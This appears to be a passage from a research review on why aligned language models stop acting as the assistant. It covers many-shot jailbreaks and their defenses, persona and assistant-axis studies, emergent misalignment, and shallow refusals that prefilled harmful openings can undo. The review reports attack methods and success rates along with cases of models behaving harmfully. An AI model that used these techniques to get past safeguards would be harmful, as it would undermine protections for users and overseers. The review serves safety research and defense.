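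The drift shows that the examples gradually change how the model represents the question, which is also compatible with the Bayesian account. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and check whether its hidden states move in the same direction.

### Defenses that act near the reply

Chen and colleagues reasoned that if harmful examples act like harmful training, an example of refusal should counteract them. Their defense adds one fixed exchange, a harmful question followed by a refusal, after the user's request. The table compares the success rates of many-shot attacks with no defense, with this one, and with several others.

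| Defense | Model | Without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples before the prompt (Anil) | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 54% |
| Warnings before and after the prompt (Anil) | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 2% |
| Ten refusal examples in the prompt (Chen) | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Safety training on multi-turn attacks (Chen) | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 25.0% |
| One refusal example after the request (Chen) | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |

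Anil's figures are for 205 examples. Chen reports a 63.5% rate for 32 examples in the main results but for 64 in the discussion of longer prompts, so the number of examples behind that rate is uncertain.

The effect of the refusal example depended mostly on its position. Placing it at the start of the prompt reduced the success rate only to 58.0%, and placing it in the middle reduced it to 42.5%. The model's refusal rate on harmless but alarming-sounding questions rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, so it had not simply begun refusing everything.

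This pattern is hard to reconcile with the explanation from Chen and colleagues, who describe the refusal example as moving the request's internal representation back to the safe region. An example placed after the request cannot change the request's own hidden states, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. A simpler explanation is that text just before the reply strongly influences it, as with the fresh assistant headers that Zhang and colleagues inserted to restore refusals.

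Ackerman and Panickssery changed the model instead of the prompt, and their results contradict Anil's conclusion about the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. Half of the attacks used invented labels for the user and assistant, which attackers would have to rely on if the company running the model removed the real chat markers from users' messages.

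This training made the slope much flatter and in some tests eliminated it. In the test that used insults, the slope went from −0.013 to +0.001, so additional examples no longer helped the attacker. After 48 examples of insulting replies, an AI judge rated 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 100% of the fine-tuned model's. On harmful questions from the dataset used in training, the share of appropriate replies rose from 56% to 98%. The fine-tuned model learned a harmless number task from examples as well as the original model did.

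Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to the invented labels in their training data. But they tested only one small model, with prompts of up to 8,192 tokens, a sixteenth of the length that Kim and colleagues used with the same model. On the harmful questions the slope was shallower but still negative, and they estimate that attacks would begin to succeed again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. The original finding about the slope therefore does not hold for all post-training, but it is unclear whether anyone can flatten the slope for very long prompts.

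### How newer models respond

Many-shot attacks were less effective on the larger models that Chen and colleagues tested. Without added defenses, the success rate was 10.2% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with 256 examples, it was only 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. However, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much more vulnerable to several attacks that escalate over a conversation.

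Very few in-context examples can still change the behavior of some more recent models. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight answers containing risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They presented the same answers either as an assistant's replies to earlier questions or as documents to consult, then asked 64 other questions, most of them unrelated to the advice.

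With financial advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to these questions 30.0 percentage points more often after the example replies than after the documents. With sports advice, the difference was 31.6 points. The rate after the documents alone was below 1%, but it rose from zero to 68.0% when the researchers told the model to continue the style and attitude of the financial documents. The model evidently responded to whether the prompt presented the text as behavior to continue. Length is not a plausible cause, since there were only eight answers.

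The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1, where the gap for financial advice was 10.9 points, and several other models showed no effect. Liu and colleagues screened models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Training can apparently make a model much less likely to adopt harmful behavior from its context, though the companies have not said what they changed.

Broader security tests also show large differences between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack the testers ran, but some attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results cover jailbreaks in general, so they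 give only a rough idea of how the same models would handle prompts containing hundreds of examples.

### Comparing aligned models with their base models

Two of these studies also tested a base model, so they can be used to examine whether long prompts cause reversion. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on many-shot prompts. The instruction-tuned model started with a lower estimated probability of unsafe behavior. As examples were added, the Bayesian formula's estimate rose for both models and then leveled off.

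Many-shot attacks are better described as learning from context than as a return to base model behavior. They look like reversion by the strict definition because the examples push both models toward the same pattern. In Anil's insult experiment, however, an aligned model answers harmless questions with insults after enough examples, even though a base model has no particular tendency to do so. The prompt supplies the new behavior, and the model picks it up using an ability it retained from before post-training.

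Kim and colleagues gave the same prompts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model was vulnerable to harmful examples but resisted after harmless ones. The instruction-tuned model was better at resisting harmful examples but more vulnerable after harmless ones. This suggests that harmless filler does not simply return a model to base behavior, since we would expect the instruction-tuned model to resist about as well as the base model if the filler had merely undone its post-training.

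This evidence comes from one small model, and a base model can score as safe by writing irrelevant text. The jailbreak instruction at the start of these prompts may also explain the contrast. An aligned model may be more likely than its base model to obey an instruction to ignore its restrictions, just as InstructGPT complied more readily than GPT-3 with requests for toxic text.

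## What the model becomes when it stops acting as the assistant

A long prompt can stop an aligned model from refusing without making it behave like its base model, so there must be other ways for the model to behave when it stops acting as the assistant. In one influential account, the assistant is a character that the model writes, one of many it learned from its training data. If so, the model might instead write as another character, continue a document, or produce nonsense.

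### Post-training as the choice of a character

A base model predicting the next line of a novel or a forum thread has to predict what a particular person would say. The pseudonymous writer janus built on this idea in "Simulators", a 2022 essay that describes GPT as simulating how texts unfold. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, a blog post about the essay, gives the example of a user who got a poor answer from GPT, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question. GPT was completing a text both times, but only the second text implied a clever speaker.

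Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, applied this idea to post-training. All three work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and they credit janus and several others with the general idea. The formal version of the persona selection model has four parts:

- Pretraining teaches a model a probability distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the assistant, such as a helpful one, a rude one and a manipulative one.
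- Each post-training example acts as evidence. It raises the probability of versions of the assistant that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others.
- The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can shift it again. Many-shot prompts, for example, supply overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.
- The character's traits largely determine what the AI system does, so the way to predict its behavior is to ask what the assistant would do.

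The assistant is an unusual character because developers had to invent it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarizes an argument from nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025) that post-training never coherently defines the assistant, so the model fills in this underspecified fictional role with patterns from its training data.

The persona selection model allows for cases in which a language model doesn't write as any version of the assistant. Marks and colleagues describe ChatGPT's response to a repeated word as the assistant persona "breaking down". They also sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers often use to mark where text will be filled in. Claude replied with many lines of Python code, apparently continuing a program that sends messages to Claude. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6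 a request, without chat markers, for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

Some effects of post-training remain when an aligned model continues a document outside the chat format. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that promised a harmless task for one result of a coin flip and a harmful task for the other. The model gave a clearly higher probability to the result that led to the harmless task, while its base model typically gave each result about 50%. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, again without chat markers, it always changed the subject.

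### A direction that measures closeness to the assistant

A model's hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If some direction in that space separates the assistant from other characters, the state's position along that direction shows how assistant-like the model currently is.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it 240 questions in every role. With five versions of each role's instructions, this gave 1,200 replies per role. An automatic judge picked out the replies in which the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of those replies. They did the same for replies the model gave as itself. The assistant axis is a simple difference:

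average for the default assistant − average for the fully played roles

As a check, they calculated the direction along which the roles varied most, without telling the method which replies came from the assistant. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant was near the consultants' end. Its cosine similarity to the assistant axis was above 0.71 in each model's middle layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

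The researchers then changed the models' hidden states by adding or subtracting a multiple of the axis. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. When its hidden states were pushed away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. A stronger push often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Part of the axis already exists in base models. Lu and colleagues took this direction from aligned models, added it to the hidden states of the base versions of Gemma and Llama, and had those models continue sentences such as "My job is to". The continuations described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. So post-training seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters and added the association with AI later.

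A low value on the axis does not show that an aligned model has moved toward its base model. The axis compares the assistant with other characters that the same aligned model plays while answering questions. The comparison did not include plain document continuation, which is what a base model does, so we can't assume that continuation has a low value.

The axis also depends on language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) calculated it separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two English runs. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less like the English one. A model that has only changed language could therefore appear to have left its assistant character when measured on the English axis.

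### Drift in ordinary conversations

Lu and colleagues used the axis to follow conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user. Their models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, and messages that pressed a model to describe its inner experience all had this effect.

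The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so the model's position depended less on buildup over the conversation than the word "drift" suggests. In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen returned to the assistant's usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

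Moving away from the assistant made harmful replies more likely but did not guarantee them. Qwen was about as far from the assistant when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful replies as the demon. Across roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with later harmful replies, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

To keep models in their normal range, the researchers set a minimum value on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If h is a hidden state, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1 and τ is the minimum, the new hidden state is

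h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. A hidden state with a value of 3 on the axis gives min(3 − 5, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the value up to 5. A hidden state with a value of 8 stays as it is. The researchers applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose these settings because they did best on the same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. They also used capping to replay conversations that had gone badly. In one, Llama had originally encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, gradually over the conversation. In the replay, its replies acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

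The minimum value doesn't transfer well between languages. Yoo and colleagues found that a minimum chosen for English would alter Qwen's normal assistant behavior in all 30 other languages they tested.

Long coding sessions can also change how a model presents itself. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stopped a real session of 1,242 user turns at several points and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but choose Python after hours of coding. The researchers scored how assistant-like the answers were on a scale from 0 to 3, and 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. The change often appeared early instead of growing with the session.

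This seems to conflict with Lu's finding that coding keeps models close to the assistant, but Lu's conversations were far shorter, and Ding and colleagues measured the wording of answers, not hidden states. A model that names a favorite language may still be the same assistant in a more relaxed style. For degenerate inputs, the more informative result is that real work changed most models' answers more than a long stretch of meaningless text did.

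Models can also drift toward the assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models lost an assigned role within eight rounds of conversation, or gradually stopped following a user's instructions and returned to their default behavior. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both sides were copies of the same model, their replies settled into that model's characteristic style, whatever the topic. None of these results looks like a return to plain text prediction.

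### What remains when a model plays someone else

An aligned model can write as a dog because the user asked it to play one, or because it is writing a story about one. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Are My Names* that these two cases differ inside the model. They studied Gemma 3 4B with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into features that often correspond to recognizable ideas or habits. The model answered as itself, played a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog, or wrote stories.

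The model kept much of the assistant's character when it role-played, but little of it when it wrote stories. One feature that makes the model validate a user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies, whether the model was answering as itself or playing any of the four roles. In contrast, most features linked to the assistant's traits and identity were active in no more than 2.2% of stories.

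Danilov and colleagues also found two features associated with immersion in a character. One was active in 4.3% of the assistant's ordinary replies, but in 23% of its replies to users who expressed stress. In some of these replies, the assistant added stage directions or adopted a theatrical style that nobody requested. The researchers confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B, but they did not examine base models or degenerate inputs. Their method could still help identify reversion, because text that lacks both the assistant's style and its internal features would be a better candidate than text that lacks only the style.

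### Losing the ability to hold a character

In the cases so far, the model changes characters but can still play one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests that this ability can itself deteriorate. The models it studied had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on insecure code. If fine-tuning had only selected a misaligned character, the models should still be able to play many others well. In persona-model collapse, the characters a model plays become cruder and less consistent.

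The researchers compared three versions of each of four large chat models: the original, one trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. They call the original "base", but it is not a base model in the usual sense. Each version played 100 characters and answered 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

Training on insecure code pushed answers toward the extremes. In GPT-4o, the share of 0s and 5s rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Averaged over the four models, the KL divergence from the original distribution of answers was 2.03 bits after insecure code and 0.57 bits after secure code.

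Two other measures separate differences between characters from inconsistency within one:

- Susceptibility is the spread of the characters' average answers, averaged over the questions. It rose by 70% after training on insecure code.
- Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to the same question. It fell by 75% after insecure code and by 60% after secure code.

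Repeated answers varied about four times as much as before with a 75% fall in robustness, and two and a half times as much with a 60% fall, so much of the inconsistency came from fine-tuning of any kind. The rise in susceptibility is also ambiguous, because characters whose average answers differ more are in one sense easier to distinguish. The loss of intermediate answers is more convincing evidence that the characters had become cruder.

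General loss of ability probably doesn't explain the results. Training on insecure code caused no detectable drop on a broad knowledge test in any of the four models, and GPT-4o still answered all 300 trials of a simple lookup task correctly. The models also didn't simply resemble the toxic characters that the researchers tried. The original models rated care and fairness low when playing those characters, while the models trained on insecure code still rated both high.

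Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3-235B as it prepared to play 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions the characters' hidden states effectively varied along, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. Variances of 2, 2 and 2 give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 2, even though the total variance is the same. If every character becomes darker by the same amount, the ratio doesn't change, so a fall in the ratio means the characters have changed relative to one another.

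In the final layer, the ratio fell 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. Qwen3 is also a difficult test case because both kinds of fine-tuning badly damaged its ordinary answers. Its coherence score fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 51.2 after insecure code and to 45.6 after secure code. The internal evidence for collapse is therefore weaker than the evidence from the answers.

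A degenerate input does not change the model's weights, so it cannot cause this kind of lasting damage. It could still cause the same kind of failure temporarily, and the same questionnaire could test for that.

### Telling the outcomes apart

A model that stops writing as the assistant can end up in one of three conditions.

| Outcome | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Another coherent character | Qwen answers as an economist born in São Paulo | The text still replies to the user, and the character stays stable under further questions |
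| Document continuation | Claude continues a Python program | The text is readable but doesn't reply to anyone, and the base model finds it likely after the same input |
| Incoherent text | GPT-3.5 repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit | The text has no stable subject or speaker, and repeated runs don't reveal one |

The most useful first check is whether the text is readable, because a model that has stopped making sense could otherwise appear to have changed character. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) had an automatic judge label each reply as fitting a persona, not fitting it or being degenerate. They discarded any test in which at least a quarter of the replies were degenerate.

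If the text is readable, the next question is whether it replies to the user. A character in the text doesn't show that it does, because documents also contain characters, who aren't answering the user. When many-shot prompts lead a model to insult the user, the model has taken on another character, since the insults are still replies.

A single output can also change from one kind of text to another, as when ChatGPT produced nonsense after a repeated word and then a copied passage. These labels describe only the text. Even incoherent text can be base model behavior, so showing that a model has reverted still requires comparing it with the base model.

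### Whether personas explain anything

Saying that a model has adopted a malicious persona may only redescribe the malicious text it wrote. This objection is harder to dismiss because Marks and colleagues attribute simple arithmetic mistakes, self-contradictions and failures caused by meaningless strings to a model simulating the assistant badly. They may be right, but if any behavior unlike a person's can count as a faulty simulation, it is hard to say what would refute the account. *Jan's Shortform* raises a different doubt, that thinking of models as simulators is productive for base models but does not easily describe what post-training does to them.

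We can use personas to predict differences that a description of the text would miss. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code that nobody requested can make it broadly misaligned, but training on the same code does not have this effect if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The outputs are the same in both cases, but unrequested insecure code suggests a character who sabotages users, rather than one who follows instructions.

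The assistant axis also provides causal evidence. Lu and colleagues defined it using ordinary questions put to role-played characters, yet changing a model's position on it also changed how the model responded to jailbreaks and to users in distress. Costa and Vicente's results show that claims about personas can be tested and found wrong. If training on insecure code had merely selected one of the toxic characters they tested, the model's moral ratings should have matched that character's, but they did not.

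Mukherjee and colleagues give some statistical support. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behavior appeared in other fields. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the rates inside and outside the trained field fell close to a straight line. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth fairly well, typically explaining 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery. This pattern would be expected if training changed a general trait. However, earlier researchers found similar lines for the accuracy of classifiers, which have no personas, so the pattern can occur without one.

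The persona account describes how a model behaves after a degenerate input better than it explains why the model stops acting as the assistant. It gives no reason why ChatGPT should break character after a few hundred copies of "poem" but not after five. The dilution of attention offers a reason, because it increases with the number of copies.

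## How far into a reply post-training changes the model

How much assistant behavior remains after a degenerate input may also depend on how far the model is into its reply, because post-training tends to change the first few words more than later ones. Researchers study this change by running an aligned model and its base model on the same text and comparing their predictions token by token.

### Comparing predictions token by token

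In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested which words post-training affects. They generated an aligned model's reply to a question by always choosing the most likely token. For each token in the reply, they then gave the base model the question and the reply before that token, and checked how highly it ranked the token.

Averaged over 1,000 questions, the token produced by the chat version of Llama 2 7B was also the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of base and aligned models gave similar results.

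Most of the remaining tokens set the tone or structure of the reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The facts usually matched the base model's predictions. In a reply about a dog breed, for example, the base model's first choices included the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length.

The two models' predictions also became more similar as the reply went on. After about five tokens, the aligned model's output token ranked, on average, within the base model's top five. Near the end of a reply, the base model could assign that token a probability close to 1.

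If post-training changes so little, a good prompt might have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues gave base models a general instruction and three example answers written in an assistant's style. With this prompt, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their post-trained versions on the researchers' tests.

These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis for ordinary questions, but the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of their importance, because a single "cannot" can reverse the meaning of a reply.

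The base model's input at every step also included the aligned model's reply up to that point. Given half of a polite, well-organized answer, any good text predictor will predict a second half in the same style. Agreement between the two models late in a reply may therefore mean that the base model is continuing the assistant's style, not that the aligned model has returned to base model behavior.

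In the repeated-word attack, ChatGPT was often hundreds of tokens into its reply when it diverged. Measurements on ordinary answers can't establish whether it had passed the point where post-training has much effect. A direct test would run a base model and its aligned version over the same long repetition and measure the KL divergence between their predictions at each position.

### The opening words of a refusal

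Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison on harmful text in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, then ran the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B over those answers.

The KL divergence between the aligned model and its base model was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Given the start of a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted the rest much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

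The researchers also tested what base models do once a refusal has begun. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the models' replies to the same requests harmful when the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply.

| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
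| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model can usually complete a refusal without any safety training, since people who write "I cannot" rarely then do what they declined to do. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it start its replies with a phrase like this. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

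The same tendency makes a model less safe when its reply opens with compliance. Most of Llama 2 7B Chat's protection against these requests depended on how its reply began. It almost never gave harmful replies on its own, but it did so 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied the first 40.

Qi and colleagues explain why ordinary post-training does little to prevent this. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write example refusals don't first write half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

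### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, by Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), offers a mathematical explanation. Training adjusts a model's weights according to the gradient, which measures how the training loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Tokens that the model already predicts confidently contribute little to the gradient.

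The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability, p, which the model computes by giving every possible token a score and applying the softmax function. As the correct token's score rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p. The gradient on that score therefore has a size of 0.98 when p is 0.02, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Suppose developers train a base model to answer a harmful request with "Sorry, I cannot help with that". The table below uses invented probabilities and leaves out the comma.

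| Token | Base model's probability | Push during training |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| I | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| cannot | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| help | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| with | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| that | 0.99 | 0.01 |

"Sorry" accounts for 62% of the total push, and the first two tokens together account for 88%. The first update therefore mostly makes the model more likely to begin a refusal. The later tokens remain easy to predict, so they also contribute little to the next update.

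Suppose the base model begins its replies to harmful requests with "Sure" 70% of the time and, after "Sure", gives harmful instructions 90% of the time. It then does both in 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of its replies. If training cuts the probability of "Sure" to 1% and changes nothing else, that rate drops to 0.9%. But someone who can start the model's reply with "Sure" will still get harmful instructions 90% of the time.

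Lyu and colleagues state the argument more generally. Let A be the matrix that records how each token's probability responds to a small change in each token's score. The sum of its squared entries satisfies

‖A‖² ≤ 1 − p²

where p is the probability of the expected next token. When p is 0.99, the bound is about 0.02, so small changes in the scores can hardly affect the probabilities. The proof assumes a limit on how strongly the scores respond to the weights, which means that a small change in the weights has little effect either. The researchers then show by induction that later predictions stay close to the base model's over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps. The result covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

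The main assumption is that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token once a reply is under way. Lyu and colleagues checked this on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off far below certainty. They argue that probabilities around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable. But when p is 0.5, the bound is 0.75, which is too loose to be useful.

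The length of replies also weakens the argument. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama 2 Chat is 325 tokens long. If each later token had even a moderate effect in training, their combined effect could outweigh that of the first few. The argument explains well why an individual late token changes the model less, but it doesn't establish how shallow the result of real training should be.

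### Training a model to recover

If models fail to recover from harmful openings because they have had no practice, training them on examples of recovery should help. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The rest of the time, they supplied the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to break off and refuse. They also mixed in harmless questions with the model's original answers to keep its other behavior as unchanged as possible.

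The table shows how often several attacks produced harmful replies before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string added to the request (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct requests) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

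The model's scores on knowledge, mathematics and programming tests barely changed, and its general helpfulness score fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5. Its KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions. Qi and colleagues caution that this alone would not prove the model was safer, because KL divergence measures how much two models differ, not which one behaves better. The attack results are more important evidence about its safety.

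The training also generalized only partly. Lyu and colleagues devised a test in which the model had to continue a reply that began with a refusal and then switched to a short piece of a harmful answer. A model that had learned only to open with a refusal might fail this test. They used the test, with 50 tokens of harmful text, to compare three ways of further training Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Further training | Harmful replies when harmful text opens the reply | Harmful replies when it interrupts a refusal |
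|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from interrupted refusals | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training on harmful openings helped with both attacks, but much less with interrupted refusals. With 100 tokens of harmful text, the failure rate for interrupted refusals rose to 34.3%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that making refusals deeper is an incomplete goal, and that a model should be able to leave a harmful continuation wherever it begins. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, similarly called deep alignment necessary but not sufficient in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*.

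The choice and order of training examples can also affect how far into a reply training changes the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimization with a version that introduces examples in stages. It measures how strongly each method suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. Across three models, this measure averaged 3.3 with the ordinary method and 9.0 with the staged one, so even the ordinary method had some effect well beyond the opening.

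### Tokens that the base model favors

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, looked for signs of the base model in particular tokens. They call a token base-favored if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does at the same point in the text.

Harmful requests with compliant openings had about 45 base-favored tokens at each of the first few positions and 35 from position 15 onward. For harmless requests, the counts were 30 and 25. The KL divergence on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 to 0.5 over the reply. Most of the base-favored tokens were punctuation, formatting or common words, not harmful content.

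Bach and colleagues treat base-favored tokens as a sign that safety training is incomplete. This is questionable, because a token that training has successfully suppressed is also base-favored by definition. Any difference between the two models produces some base-favored tokens, since each model's probabilities must sum to one. The counts of these tokens were also highest at the start of the reply, where training had changed the model most. It is better to read the counts as another measure of how much the models differ.

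For the counts, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with the instruct version of the earlier Llama 3 8B, so some of the difference may come from the change in Llama version rather than from post-training.

A separate, more informative experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At each step of a reply, the researchers lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more than the Instruct model did, in proportion to the difference. This exaggerates the changes from post-training. When the researchers supplied a four-token compliant opening, the adjustment reduced harmful replies from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by no more than about a percentage point.

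The result suggests that post-training still made the model favor safer text after the opening, but too weakly to change most replies. If the aligned model had predicted exactly what its base model did there, there would have been no difference to exaggerate. A model can therefore produce the same harmful answer as its base model without fully reverting to the base model's predictions.

Bach and colleagues argue that the late effect is weak because later tokens depend on a longer context and so receive a weaker training signal, while early tokens matter more because they influence everything after them. The recovery experiment fits Lyu and colleagues' account better. It took only 256 examples to train the model to refuse after as many as 100 tokens of harmful text, so a late position does not in itself prevent learning. The gradient should be large at that point because the refusal was unexpected.

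### Writing the safety decision first

Another approach is to accept that the start of a reply has an outsized effect and put an explicit decision there. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models begin each reply by briefly assessing the user's intent, then deciding whether to comply or refuse, before writing the answer. They used reinforcement learning to reward the correct decision in conversations that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

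With this training, the average share of safe replies on five sets of such conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. Without the training, the instruction to assess and decide raised the averages only to 66.3% and 71.8%. The training also led to more refusals of harmless requests. On one test, Llama's rate of such refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4%.

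Ma and colleagues then compared the trained model with an untrained one that had the same instruction. The KL divergence between them extended beyond the first few tokens to the positions where the assessment normally appears, peaked near the decision and then faded. The researchers conclude that training moved the safety-relevant change from the opening words into the assessment and decision.

The measurement is indirect. To compare the two models fairly, the researchers ran both over the same reply, which the original chat model had written without the instruction and which contained no assessment or decision. They then marked where the decision usually falls in the trained model's own output and compared that position with the KL curve. The curve therefore shows how far into a reply the trained model differs, but not how much it differs while writing an assessment.

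The model labeled "base" is also an ordinary chat model without the instruction. The result concerns a further round of safety training, so it can't show how far the trained model was from a pretrained base model.

Intervening directly on the decision gives stronger evidence that it matters. When the researchers wrote in a decision to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely. When they wrote in a decision to comply, the untrained models' safety collapsed but the trained models remained much safer, so training had evidently changed the answer as well as the decision before it.

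This protection was also limited when the researchers followed a forced refusal with the beginning of a harmful answer. A few tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model resisted short openings well and weakened gradually as they grew longer, but training helped Qwen3 little in this test. Ma and colleagues designed the method for attackers who control only the user's messages and so could not insert text this way.

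### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before answering, so a change limited to the first few tokens would be less useful for them. The clearest measurements come from mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, to compare the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with checkable answers.

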